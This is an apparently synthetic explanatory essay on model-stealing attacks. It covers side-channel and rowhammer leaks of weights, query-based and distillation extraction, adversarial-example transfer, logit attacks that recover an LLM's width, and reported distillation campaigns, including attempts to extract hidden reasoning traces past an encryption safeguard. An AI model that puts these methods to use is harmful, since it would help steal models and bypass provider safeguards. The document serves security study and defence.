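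The leaked bits greatly improved the substitute on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, but on traffic signs 8% of the data was already enough for a good substitute. The leak was more useful for preparing adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 correctly classified 62.58% of the examples prepared on the architecture-only substitute, but only 1.89% of those prepared using leaked bits.

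The full attack on ResNet-18 took 17.3 days. Concentrating on the first bits took 10.4 days and gave nearly the same result, with 88.65% accuracy and 90.6% fidelity. After 3.9 days, accuracy was only 77%.

A thief may be able to do as well without reading any weights from the hardware. Rakin and colleagues also compared *DeepSteal* with MixMatch, a way of training on few labels that Jagielski and colleagues had used to copy models. On CIFAR-10 with another architecture, WideResNet-28, MixMatch reached 93.2% accuracy and 93.9% fidelity without leaked bits, compared with 90.35% and 91.82% for *DeepSteal*. The architecture-only figures in the table therefore understate what a thief can achieve by better training. Rakin and colleagues point out that an attacker could also combine the two methods.

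The owner can block this attack by keeping the weights encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside the processor. Rakin and colleagues warn that this can slow the model considerably, especially if it is too large for the protected part of memory.

### Splitting a query attack into layers

A side channel can also help the query attacks, which calculate weights from the points where a neuron switches on or off. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) used a probe to read whether a chosen neuron was on or off.

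This is much easier to measure than a weight. On their microcontroller, the software computes ReLU by copying a number's sign into all 32 bits of another number, so the chip handles either 32 ones or 32 zeros. This keeps ReLU's running time constant to protect against timing attacks, but it makes the difference in radiation easier to detect.

The neuron in the earlier example switches where 3x + 4y = 10. With y fixed at 1, the attacker sees that it is off at x = 0 and on at x = 5. He tries x = 2.5 and finds it on, then 1.25 and finds it off, and keeps halving the gap. After 20 steps, he knows the switching point, x = 2, to within about 0.000005. He finds enough switching points to solve for the neuron's weights and bias up to scale. Once he has the whole layer, he attacks the next one as a separate one-layer network.

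The probe also solves several problems with query attacks. The attacker knows which neuron each switching point belongs to and doesn't need the model's scores. By comparing the neurons' signals, he can sort them into those that are on and those that are off. He then has to test only two possibilities for the whole layer, instead of every combination of signs. If a neuron is nearly always on, he can recover its weights from the next layer.

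The attacker still has to know the architecture, and the last layer has no ReLU to measure. Coqueret and colleagues trained that layer on the victim's labels instead. They also added a signal to mark when ReLU was running, though they argue that an attacker could recognise ReLU from the radiation.

They report extracting a fully connected network with 1,721,802 weights, nearly twice as many as in the largest network that earlier query attacks had targeted. The copy gave the same label as the victim on 93.2% of inputs. They also extracted a shortened MobileNet with 5,234 weights, and that copy agreed with its victim on 88.4% of inputs. Most earlier query attacks would have failed on the MobileNet because of its convolutional and pooling layers. For both networks, more than 95% of the adversarial examples made using the copy also fooled the victim.

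### How complete are the copies?

Among the combined attacks, Coqueret and colleagues' method comes closest to recovering a whole network of more than a million weights by measurement. *DeepSteal* produced substitutes for larger models, including a VGG-11 with 132 million weights, but used training to fill in what the leak had missed. None of these copies is functionally equivalent to its victim, since even the best classifies more than 1% of the test images differently. In Qaiss and colleagues' simulation, power analysis alone produced a working copy of VGG-11, but only without noise.

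Mohammadi and colleagues say that *NNLeak*, a power attack on specialised AI chips, extracted full models. Qaiss and colleagues, writing later, know of no earlier attack that recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from a device such as a camera or drone. Both statements can be true if the *NNLeak* models were small or untrained.

Rakin and colleagues also mention an attack that copied a whole model by reading unencrypted data on its way to a graphics chip. That data includes the weights, so the attacker doesn't have to infer them from faint signals. Encrypting the connection would stop this attack.

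## How good is a substitute trained on the victim's answers, and does the right architecture improve it?

The most common way to copy a model is distillation, in which the attacker trains a substitute on the victim model's answers. The attacker needs no probe, and the method works on networks far larger than any whose weights researchers have calculated from answers.

Orekondy and colleagues tested how little such an attacker needs to know. Their victims were four ResNet-34 networks, and the attacker didn't know the training data or even what the victim's possible answers meant. The attacker sent the victim 60,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trained a second ResNet-34 to give the same probabilities.

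| Victim's task | Classes that also appear in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 stages of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The second substitute classified 68% of the birds correctly after training on photographs that included almost none of the species. It could learn from these photographs because the victim gives even a photograph of a bus a probability for every species, and those probabilities show how the victim responds to particular colours and shapes. Starting with weights from a network already trained on ImageNet also helped.

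The $30 copy mentioned earlier, which imitated an online service that describes faces, reached only 76% to 82% of the service's performance.

Owners can defend their models by giving less informative answers, with mixed results. When Orekondy and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two decimal places, the substitute object classifier kept 99% of its accuracy. Much finer rounding had stopped an attack that calculates weights. Returning only the top label does more to reduce a substitute's accuracy. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) found that this cut the accuracy of a substitute bird classifier from 54.8% to 18%. But a substitute traffic-sign classifier fell only from 92.4% to 91.6%, probably because a single label leaves out less when there are 43 classes instead of 200.

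Atli and colleagues also built a filter meant to distinguish an attacker's images from a customer's. For four of their five victims, it caught at least 93% of the ImageNet queries and wrongly flagged no more than 7% of normal ones. For the fifth, a model that recognises everyday objects, it did little better than chance because ImageNet is full of everyday objects too. The same problem arises whenever an attacker's images resemble the customers' own. Atli and colleagues conclude that a service selling large numbers of cheap queries can't prevent copying.

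### Better training, fewer queries

Jagielski and colleagues showed in 2019 that how the attacker trains the substitute can matter more than the number of queries. They tested this on CIFAR-10, against a victim with 95.75% accuracy. The attacker had all 50,000 of the victim's training images, but not the labels. Plain training used only the images the attacker had sent to the victim. Semi-supervised training, by the MixMatch method, also used the other images, estimating their labels during training.

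| Queries | Plain training: accuracy / fidelity | MixMatch: accuracy / fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% / 53.61% | 87.98% / 88.79% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% / 73.96% | 90.63% / 91.39% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% / 87.37% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

MixMatch with 250 queries beat plain training with 4,000. Orekondy and colleagues give the going rate as $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so 250 would cost at most 50 cents. But few attackers have the victim's own training images, and CIFAR-10 is an easy task by today's standards.

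A harder test in the same paper showed a much smaller benefit. The victim was the model trained on a billion labelled images, which classified 84.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. The attacker got its answers for about 130,000 photographs and used them to train a substitute that reached 64.5%. A network trained in the same way on ImageNet's public labels reached 62.5%. Using the victim's answers therefore raised accuracy by two percentage points, and the substitute gained little of the advantage that the victim had from the billion images.

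Training on the victim's answers for all 1.3 million photographs narrowed the substitute's gap with the victim but didn't close it. Measured by how often the correct label was among a model's top five, the best substitute scored 94.26% and the victim scored 97.2%. Training on ordinary labels instead of the victim's answers gave 93.70%.

### Why copies disagree

An attacker who trains two substitutes on the same answers gets two different models. Jagielski and colleagues measured the difference on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. They labelled the images with a victim model, trained ten substitutes on those labels, and counted how often the substitutes agreed with one another.

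| Inputs | Same starting weights and same order of data | Both different |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

When only one of the two settings matched, agreement on adversarial examples was about 65%.

Three things make the runs differ. Training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in a random order, adjusting the weights after each batch. A graphics chip also adds numbers in an order that changes from run to run, and the order affects the total because the chip rounds as it goes. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with the 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds up to 1.01. Each adjustment depends on the ones before, so a tiny difference early in training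 can grow into a large one.

Training doesn't remove these differences, because many sets of weights fit the data about equally well. The resulting models all recognise an obvious pair of trousers, but they disagree on a shirt that could be a coat, and even more on altered pictures and noise, which are unlike anything in the training data. Jagielski and colleagues found agreement easiest to reach on the most typical pictures.

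The same kind of accidents shaped the victim's weights, so a substitute should agree with the victim about as often as substitutes agree with each other. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set couldn't get past about 93.4% agreement. The attacker in this experiment already had the right architecture and training settings, so stealing them wouldn't raise the limit.

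That limit is specific to one image dataset and one training method. On photographs of house numbers, the same researchers' MixMatch substitute agreed with its victim 97.61% of the time. That victim classified 97.36% of the test images correctly, compared with about 90% for the clothing models, which probably explains much of the difference. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, found that substitutes reproduce a victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so a more accurate victim is easier to copy.

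### Who gets a different answer?

A substitute with 95% fidelity disagrees with the victim on 5% of cases, but the figure does not show which ones. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, looked at what this means for individuals. Three of their victim models used US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has a job or has stayed in the same home for a year. Others classified medical scans or labelled financial news as good or bad. Each substitute had the same architecture as its victim.

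For each victim, the researchers made one substitute with each of two query attacks. They then produced thousands of slight variants of each substitute by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its neurons. They used two measures of how much the variants differ. *Discrepancy* is the share of cases where the most deviant variant's answer differs from a reference model's. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases where at least one variant's answer differs from the reference model's. If three variants each change the answer for one person out of ten, and each for a different person, the discrepancy is 10% and the ambiguity is 30%.

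| Task | Fidelity | Discrepancy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Mostly above 85% | 8–10% | 20–74% |
| Employment | Above 94% | 3.8–5% | 28–65% |
| Same home | Close to 100% | Close to 0% | 40–100% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | About 96% | Below 4.4% | 30–74% |

(For the census tasks, the last two columns cover variants with no more than 3% of neurons switched off.)

The high ambiguity figures depend heavily on the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants gave a random 1% of people a different answer, almost everyone would be affected by at least one variant. A thief uses only one copy, so the discrepancy is more informative for him. It suggests that two equally faithful copies could give different answers for as many as one person in ten on the income task, but for almost nobody on the housing task.

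Baltz and colleagues also found that, on the income and employment tasks, the gap between how the copies treated Black and white people varied from one variant to another, although their overall fidelity was similar. Even if the owner has checked that the original model treats groups alike, a thief can't assume that the copy would pass the same checks.

The researchers argue that high fidelity therefore doesn't prove that a thief has the equivalent of the owner's model. That holds for a buyer who needs the same decisions as before, such as a hospital that has tested one model on its own patients and can't swap in another without testing again. Disagreements with the original matter much less to a thief who only wants accuracy. If his copy of the camera's network disagrees with the original on 5% of parts, the copy may be right on half of those.

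One weakness of the study is that all the variants are neighbours of a single substitute. Copies trained separately from different starting weights might differ more. Baltz and colleagues expect substitutes with a different architecture from the victim's to differ even more, but they didn't test this.

### Does matching the architecture raise accuracy?

To find out what the architecture contributes, an experimenter has to change only the architecture. Orekondy and colleagues came close to this. They attacked two victims, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, with seven substitutes each, ranging from AlexNet, an early and fairly simple image network, to the much more complex ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161.

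Against both the ResNet-34 and VGG-16 victims, more complex substitutes did better than the one that matched the victim's architecture, and AlexNet did worst. ResNet-34 copied VGG-16 about as well as VGG-16 copied ResNet-34. *Capacity*, the ability of a network to represent complicated patterns, helped more than matching did, and an attacker can get it by downloading a large public network. Against the face service, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 performed about equally well, so even capacity made little difference there.

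Atli and colleagues came to a less comfortable conclusion for thieves. They list a mismatched architecture among the things that weaken the attack, on the strength of these results:

| Victim model | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 substitute | VGG-16 substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers, trained from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
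| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, trained from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

In the first and third rows, the substitute with the matching architecture scores about five percentage points higher. But it and the victim both started from a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet, so they may also have begun with many of the same weights. The five points could come from the shared starting weights, the shared architecture or both.

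The drop between victims is much larger. The ResNet-34 substitute reached 94.8% against the pretrained traffic-sign model but only 54.5% against the small one. Neither substitute matched the small networks' architecture, which could explain the drop, but the small victims also had no pretraining, used a different optimiser and apparently worked on smaller images. Testing a five-layer substitute against the five-layer victim would settle the matter, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

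Later work points to image size as a likely explanation. In *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024) asked which facts revealed by a side channel help in training a substitute. They studied two such facts, the network's architecture and the width and height of its input images.

In the image-size test, the victim and the substitute were both ResNet-50 models, and the attacker sent 60,000 ImageNet photographs. One victim recognised indoor scenes from images of 32×32 pixels. A substitute that used the same size reached 88% of the victim's accuracy, while one that used 224×224 reached 43% on one test and 16% on another. The substitute with the matching size performed best in 44 of the 48 comparisons. In some cases, a substitute with the right size and 30,000 queries beat one with the wrong size and 90,000.

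The wrong image size does so much harm because it makes the labels wrong. For example, the attacker sends a sharp photograph of a library, the victim shrinks it to a 32×32 blur and labels it "corridor", and the attacker then trains the substitute to label the sharp photograph "corridor".

When Lee and colleagues fixed the image size and varied the architecture, they found, much as Orekondy and colleagues had, that a more complex substitute did better than one as complex as the victim. Knowing the exact architecture could help, but usually not by much. An owner who can't hide everything from a side channel would do better to hide the image size than the layers. But an attacker may not need a side channel to find the image size, because image networks tend to use a few standard sizes and he could try each of them.

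Oliynyk and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 180 versions of the attack against each of three victims. All the victims classified CIFAR-10 images:

| Victim model | Weights | Pretrained? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | About 5 million | No | 91.76% |
| ResNet-34 | About 21 million | No | 93.61% |
| ResNet-34 | About 21 million | Yes | 97.14% |

The attacker sent the victim between 1,000 and 45,000 images, received only labels, and trained a SimpleNet, a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34. The researchers conclude that he should choose an architecture to suit the complexity of his data and need not consider the victim's complexity. They also found that a substitute trained from scratch did better against a victim trained from scratch than against a pretrained one. Atli and colleagues similarly found that pretrained substitutes did well against pretrained victims and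 badly against the others.

In their experiments, the SimpleNet substitutes were all trained from scratch and the ResNet substitutes were all pretrained, so a difference between the two kinds could come from either the architecture or the pretraining. They also reviewed 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers and found that most had tested substitutes with a different architecture from the victim's. Researchers probably would not have kept doing this if a mismatch usually ruined the attack.

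The right architecture seems to improve a substitute's accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and a thief may be able to get the same gain from a bigger network or a better choice of pretrained weights. On a slow, cheap chip like the one in the earlier camera example, he may still want the stolen design for its speed.

### Attacks prepared on a substitute

Besides accuracy and fidelity, researchers usually measure how often adversarial examples transfer from a substitute to the victim, as *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) explains. A substitute with low accuracy can still produce examples that transfer well. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that substitutes built to prepare adversarial examples are much less accurate than those built to do the victim's job, because their purpose is to find where the victim's answer changes.

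Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published an early method of this kind in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes how it works in rounds. The attacker sends a few images to the victim and trains a substitute on the labels. The attacker then makes a new version of each image by slightly shifting every pixel in the direction that most changes the substitute's answer, and asks the victim to label the new images too. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

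The new images lie close to the substitute's decision boundary, and the victim's labels for them show whether the victim's boundary is in the same place. Orekondy and colleagues point out that the method assumed some access to data like the victim's training data, and that researchers had used it on fairly shallow networks.

The best evidence that knowing the architecture helps with such attacks comes from *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020). *DeepSniffer* recovered the architecture of a network running on an Nvidia graphics chip, then measured what difference this made to the attacks.

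A graphics chip runs each layer as one or more small programs called kernels. An attacker with access to the machine can measure how long each kernel takes and how much data it reads from and writes to memory. A classifier that used only these figures, one kernel at a time, got about 30% of kernels wrong, and over half in deep networks.

Hu and colleagues did better by borrowing a method from speech recognition. Speech recognition software interprets sounds partly by which words are likely to follow the last one. The order of layers is also partly predictable. A convolution usually comes before a ReLU, and a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution. They trained a network on the kernels of thousands of randomly generated architectures, so that it learned both what each layer looks like and what tends to follow it. They scored the result by counting edits, as in *TPUXtract*.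 The error rate was 1.7% for VGG-19, 4% for ResNet-34 and 14.4% for NASNet, a very complicated design.

Their next step is to find the connections between layers, which *TPUXtract* left mostly to guesswork. If an attacker can watch which memory addresses the chip uses, he can see when one layer reads from a place where an earlier layer wrote, which means the two are connected. Encrypting the data doesn't stop him, because he doesn't need to read it.

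The last step estimates the layers' sizes from the amount of data that each ReLU reads. Several combinations of kernel size and other settings usually fit, and the researchers picked among them at random. They took the data amounts from the chip's own performance counters instead of tapping a real memory connection, which would have been harder.

To test the result, Hu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the victim and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried to make the victim give a wrong answer chosen in advance, which is harder than causing just any mistake. They prepared each adversarial example on four substitutes at once, on the theory that an image that fools four models is more likely to fool a fifth.

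| Architectures of the four substitutes | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Mixed (SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet, DenseNet) | 14.6% |
| Four VGG networks | 18.1% |
| Four DenseNets | 25.5% |
| Four larger ResNets | 43% |
| Four versions of the recovered architecture | 75.9% |

Substitutes with the recovered architecture succeeded three times as often as the best group from another family. None of the four versions matched the victim exactly, so an attacker apparently doesn't need to get every setting right. Similarity to the victim also mattered more than capacity, since the larger ResNets did much worse than the imperfect copies of the small one. Orekondy and colleagues found the opposite for accuracy. The difference makes sense because two networks can both recognise a cat by different features, and an alteration that hides one feature may leave the other untouched. Networks with the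 same design are more likely to rely on the same features.

More than half of the improvement over the DenseNets came from going from the right family to the exact architecture, ResNet-18. But ResNet-18 is a public design, and Hu and colleagues left it out of the ResNet group they used for comparison. An attacker who had included it among his guesses could have had the right architecture without touching the hardware. He could also have found the right family by trial and error. In a further test on one pair of classes, the researchers repeatedly picked four public networks at random. The average success rate was 17% and the best was 34%, and every combination that passed 20% contained a ResNet.

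The 75.9% therefore measures the value of having the right architecture, which equals the value of stealing it only if the design is secret. The figure also comes from a single victim, and none of the studies discussed here repeated the test on a network with an unpublished design.

The right architecture also doesn't make up for a poor copy of the weights. In the rowhammer attack on a CIFAR-10 model, adversarial examples worked far better when the attacker used leaked bits of the weights as well as the architecture.

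Model owners have few low-overhead ways to stop this kind of architecture recovery. Hu and colleagues found that distorting the measurements by up to 30% only raised the average error rate from 8% to 16%. Scrambling the memory addresses would hide the connections between layers, but it can increase memory traffic up to tenfold. They suggest, but did not test, adding false reads and writes that imitate connections.

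How much an attacker gains from a better success rate depends on how many attempts he gets. Suppose he wants a camera to pass one faulty part, and his attempts are independent. At the DenseNet substitutes' 25.5% success rate, ten attempts would give him about a 95% chance of at least one success, so he would have little reason to steal the architecture. If the first failure sets off an alarm, he gets only one attempt, and the recovered architecture raises his chance of success from about one in four to three in four.

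## Do those who copy large language models need the architecture?

A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most valuable models run in their owners' data centres, where a thief can't hold a probe over the chip. Even on a small public model, *Kraken*'s antenna test only ranked guesses for three weights. But anyone can buy the valuable models' answers, and for a while those answers revealed the weights of one layer and one fact about the architecture.

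### What the scores reveal

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's *width*. The last layer multiplies the list by a table of weights to get one logit for every token the model could write next. If the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, all 100,000 logits come from 4,096 numbers, so they can't all vary independently.

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two. For each prompt, its last layer receives a list of two numbers, (a, b), and turns them into the logits a, b and a + b. Three prompts might give (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (3, 2, 5). Plotted in three dimensions, these points all lie on the plane where the third number is the sum of the first two. No prompt can produce (1, 1, 5), because that point is not on the plane.

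An attacker who doesn't know the width collects answers until each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Here the third answer equals 10/7 of the first plus 1/7 of the second, so only two answers are independent and the width must be two. With a real model, the attacker needs slightly more answers than the width. If the service returns probabilities instead of logits, the unknown amount that softmax removes can raise the count of independent answers by one.

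The plane also determines the last layer's weights, except for the choice of axes. A model that stored (a + b, b) instead of (a, b), with its last-layer weights adjusted to match, would give the same logits, so the attacker couldn't tell which version the owner has.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on OpenAI's services. For under $20, they recovered the last layers of Ada and Babbage, two small older models, and found their widths, 1,024 and 2,048. They also found GPT-3.5 Turbo's width but did not publish it, and they estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated that width at about 4,096, using under $1,000 of queries.

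Both attacks relied on services that returned the probabilities of a few likely tokens and let customers adjust the score of any token. OpenAI and Google changed their services after hearing from Carlini's team. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues write in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that many providers have since restricted access to probabilities because of such attacks. The restrictions also affect honest customers, who could use the probabilities to judge how sure a model was of its answer.

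The width is only one structural hyperparameter. It gives a rough idea of a model's size, because wider models usually have more weights, but it doesn't reveal the number of layers or what each one does. The last layer can't generate text without the others. These thefts were cheap and elegant, but nearly useless to a competitor.

### Copying by asking questions

A competitor who wants a model that writes good code can send coding problems to the victim model and train his own model on the replies. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the copy's capability depends partly on how many replies he collects and how much computing power he has for training. He doesn't need to know the victim's architecture to get either.

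Distillation is also an ordinary and often authorised technique. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for it, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. The dispute is about companies that distil a model against its owner's terms.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

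| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

All of these targets are abilities rather than details of how Claude is built. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone stealing an architecture would have had to start again, but a distiller only has to send prompts to the new model.

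The most sought-after answers are *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Providers usually hide these and show a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes an operation to extract them. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to write it out in another, a loophole that OpenAI has since closed. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

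That same September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). They accused six Chinese companies, the three in the table plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of taking billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also alleged that distillation is the core of how these companies develop their own models.

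### How strong is the evidence?

A company can count requests in its own logs, but identifying who sent them is harder. Anthropic listed the kinds of evidence it used to identify the senders, such as shared payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, but did not publish the data. OpenAI gave no technical evidence when it attributed a "core cluster" of its July traffic to people working for Moonshot, and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

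The accusers also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip sales to China. OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation and tighter export controls, according to the Chinese news report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026). Outsiders have to take much of what the companies allege on trust, though an interest in the outcome doesn't make the accusations false.

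*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article includes no reply. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the paper on its reasoning model R1 together with the referees' questions. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text those models had written.

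None of the accusers gives a figure for how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic says the models' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, concludes that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, but it relies on the American companies' disclosures.

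DeepSeek's technical papers allow a rough comparison. The company trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the 150,000 exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens each, they contained 300 million tokens, or 0.002% as many. But a model learns general knowledge and language from most of those trillions of tokens. It learns to reason and follow instructions in a later stage, from far fewer examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples at that stage for R1, so 150,000 good answers would be nearly a fifth as many, and MiniMax's 13 million would be 16 times as many. Copied answers could therefore have a large effect on the later stage, though they would have little effect at the start of training. These counts exclude anything the companies took from models other than Claude.

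*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, has the best measurement of how much a model gains from training on a stronger model's answers. It compares two versions of the same public model, Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from its successes, and the other was trained on R1's answers. The first solved 47.0% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, the second solved 72.6%, and R1 solved 79.8%.

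R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only a small part of them for each token, while Qwen2.5-32B has about 32 billion and uses them all. The substitute learned most of what the contest tested despite this very different architecture, although one contest can't measure how well it copied R1's other abilities.

### DeepSeek's dates and its $5.6 million

The agencies allege that DeepSeek copied twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. The release dates of those models don't fit that period:

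| Models on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

(The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", presumably the small versions of GPT-4.1 that came out in April 2025.)

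Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could have copied GPT-5 or the last two Claude models on the list by mid-2025. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the only listed models that were clearly available. It released new versions of both during 2025, including one of V3 in December. The agencies may therefore mean those later versions and have the end date wrong, or they may have merged evidence from several campaigns. Copying most of the listed models can't explain the original V3 and R1, which made the company famous, though the mismatch in dates doesn't clear DeepSeek.

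Their list for Moonshot has a different oddity. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download and use.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only the final training run and, as the report says, leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If that run took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as final runs did at the three companies Epoch AI compared, between 9.6% and 22.6%, the total would be about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is crude, because each of Epoch AI's shares covers a year's work on several models, but $5.6 million was clearly not the full cost of developing V3.

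The agencies object instead that the figure omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation. DeepSeek may have paid very little for that data. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model in 2025, 150,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $4,500. The objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally useful data itself. That could be a large sum, but the agencies don't estimate it. Also, data from models that came out in 2025 could not have reduced the cost of a run that ended in 2024.

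### Ready-made designs and weights

Someone copying a large language model can skip the search for an architecture because several companies publish strong *open-weight* models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. These models come with a working architecture and with weights that already encode grammar, facts and a good deal of programming knowledge.

The weights are the more valuable part. Of the 2.788 million chip-hours in V3's final run, DeepSeek spent only about 5,000 on the last stage, when the model learned to follow instructions and reason. Someone who starts from published weights and trains only on a victim's answers can skip nearly all the rest. (He may also pick up some of the victim's hidden traits, which matters for data poisoning.)

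Companies that train their own weights also borrow designs. Moonshot based the architecture of its Kimi K2 model on the one that DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, had published for V3. Kimi K2 has more experts, which are specialised blocks, and fewer attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. Moonshot has been accused of taking answers from American rivals, but it got this design legally.

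Good training data, the methods for using it and the answers of a stronger model remain scarce. Distillation can supply some of each. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can act as the reward in reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek was getting part of a training method as well as text to imitate.

Even so, leading companies keep their architectures secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's architecture, size, training data and training method. A design that doesn't make a model smarter can still be worth a lot if it makes each answer cheaper. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V2 model needed 93.3% less memory for keeping track of a conversation than its previous large model, and could write up to 5.76 times as fast. Much of this improvement came from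 the architecture. A company that spends $10 billion a year on serving customers would save $1 billion with a design that is 10% cheaper to run.

DeepSeek published that design, so nobody had to steal it. A secret design that was equally good would be well worth stealing, but only for a rival large enough to train new weights for it and serve millions of customers. Distillation wouldn't reveal the design, because a model's answers don't show how much memory the chip used to produce them. The thief would probably need internal documents or an employee willing to talk.

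The companies named in the accusations therefore did not start by recovering the victim's architecture, and did not need to. Their main obstacle was getting enough answers from the victim's model, and owners have concentrated their defences on making that harder.

### Showing customers less

Hiding the reasoning traces makes answers less useful for training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) describes an experiment that trained copies of one student model on either a stronger model's exact traces or its summaries, then tested their cybersecurity skills. The students trained on the exact traces generally did better, 新智元 reports.

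OpenAI also measured how often attackers could obtain the hidden reasoning. The success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The attackers were six AI models chosen by OpenAI, so a determined company with its own methods might do better. The test did not cover copyists who use only the final answers.

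Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest users. O'Shei, a software developer, argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an automated process is going wrong. Without it, they may not notice until the process has done something destructive.

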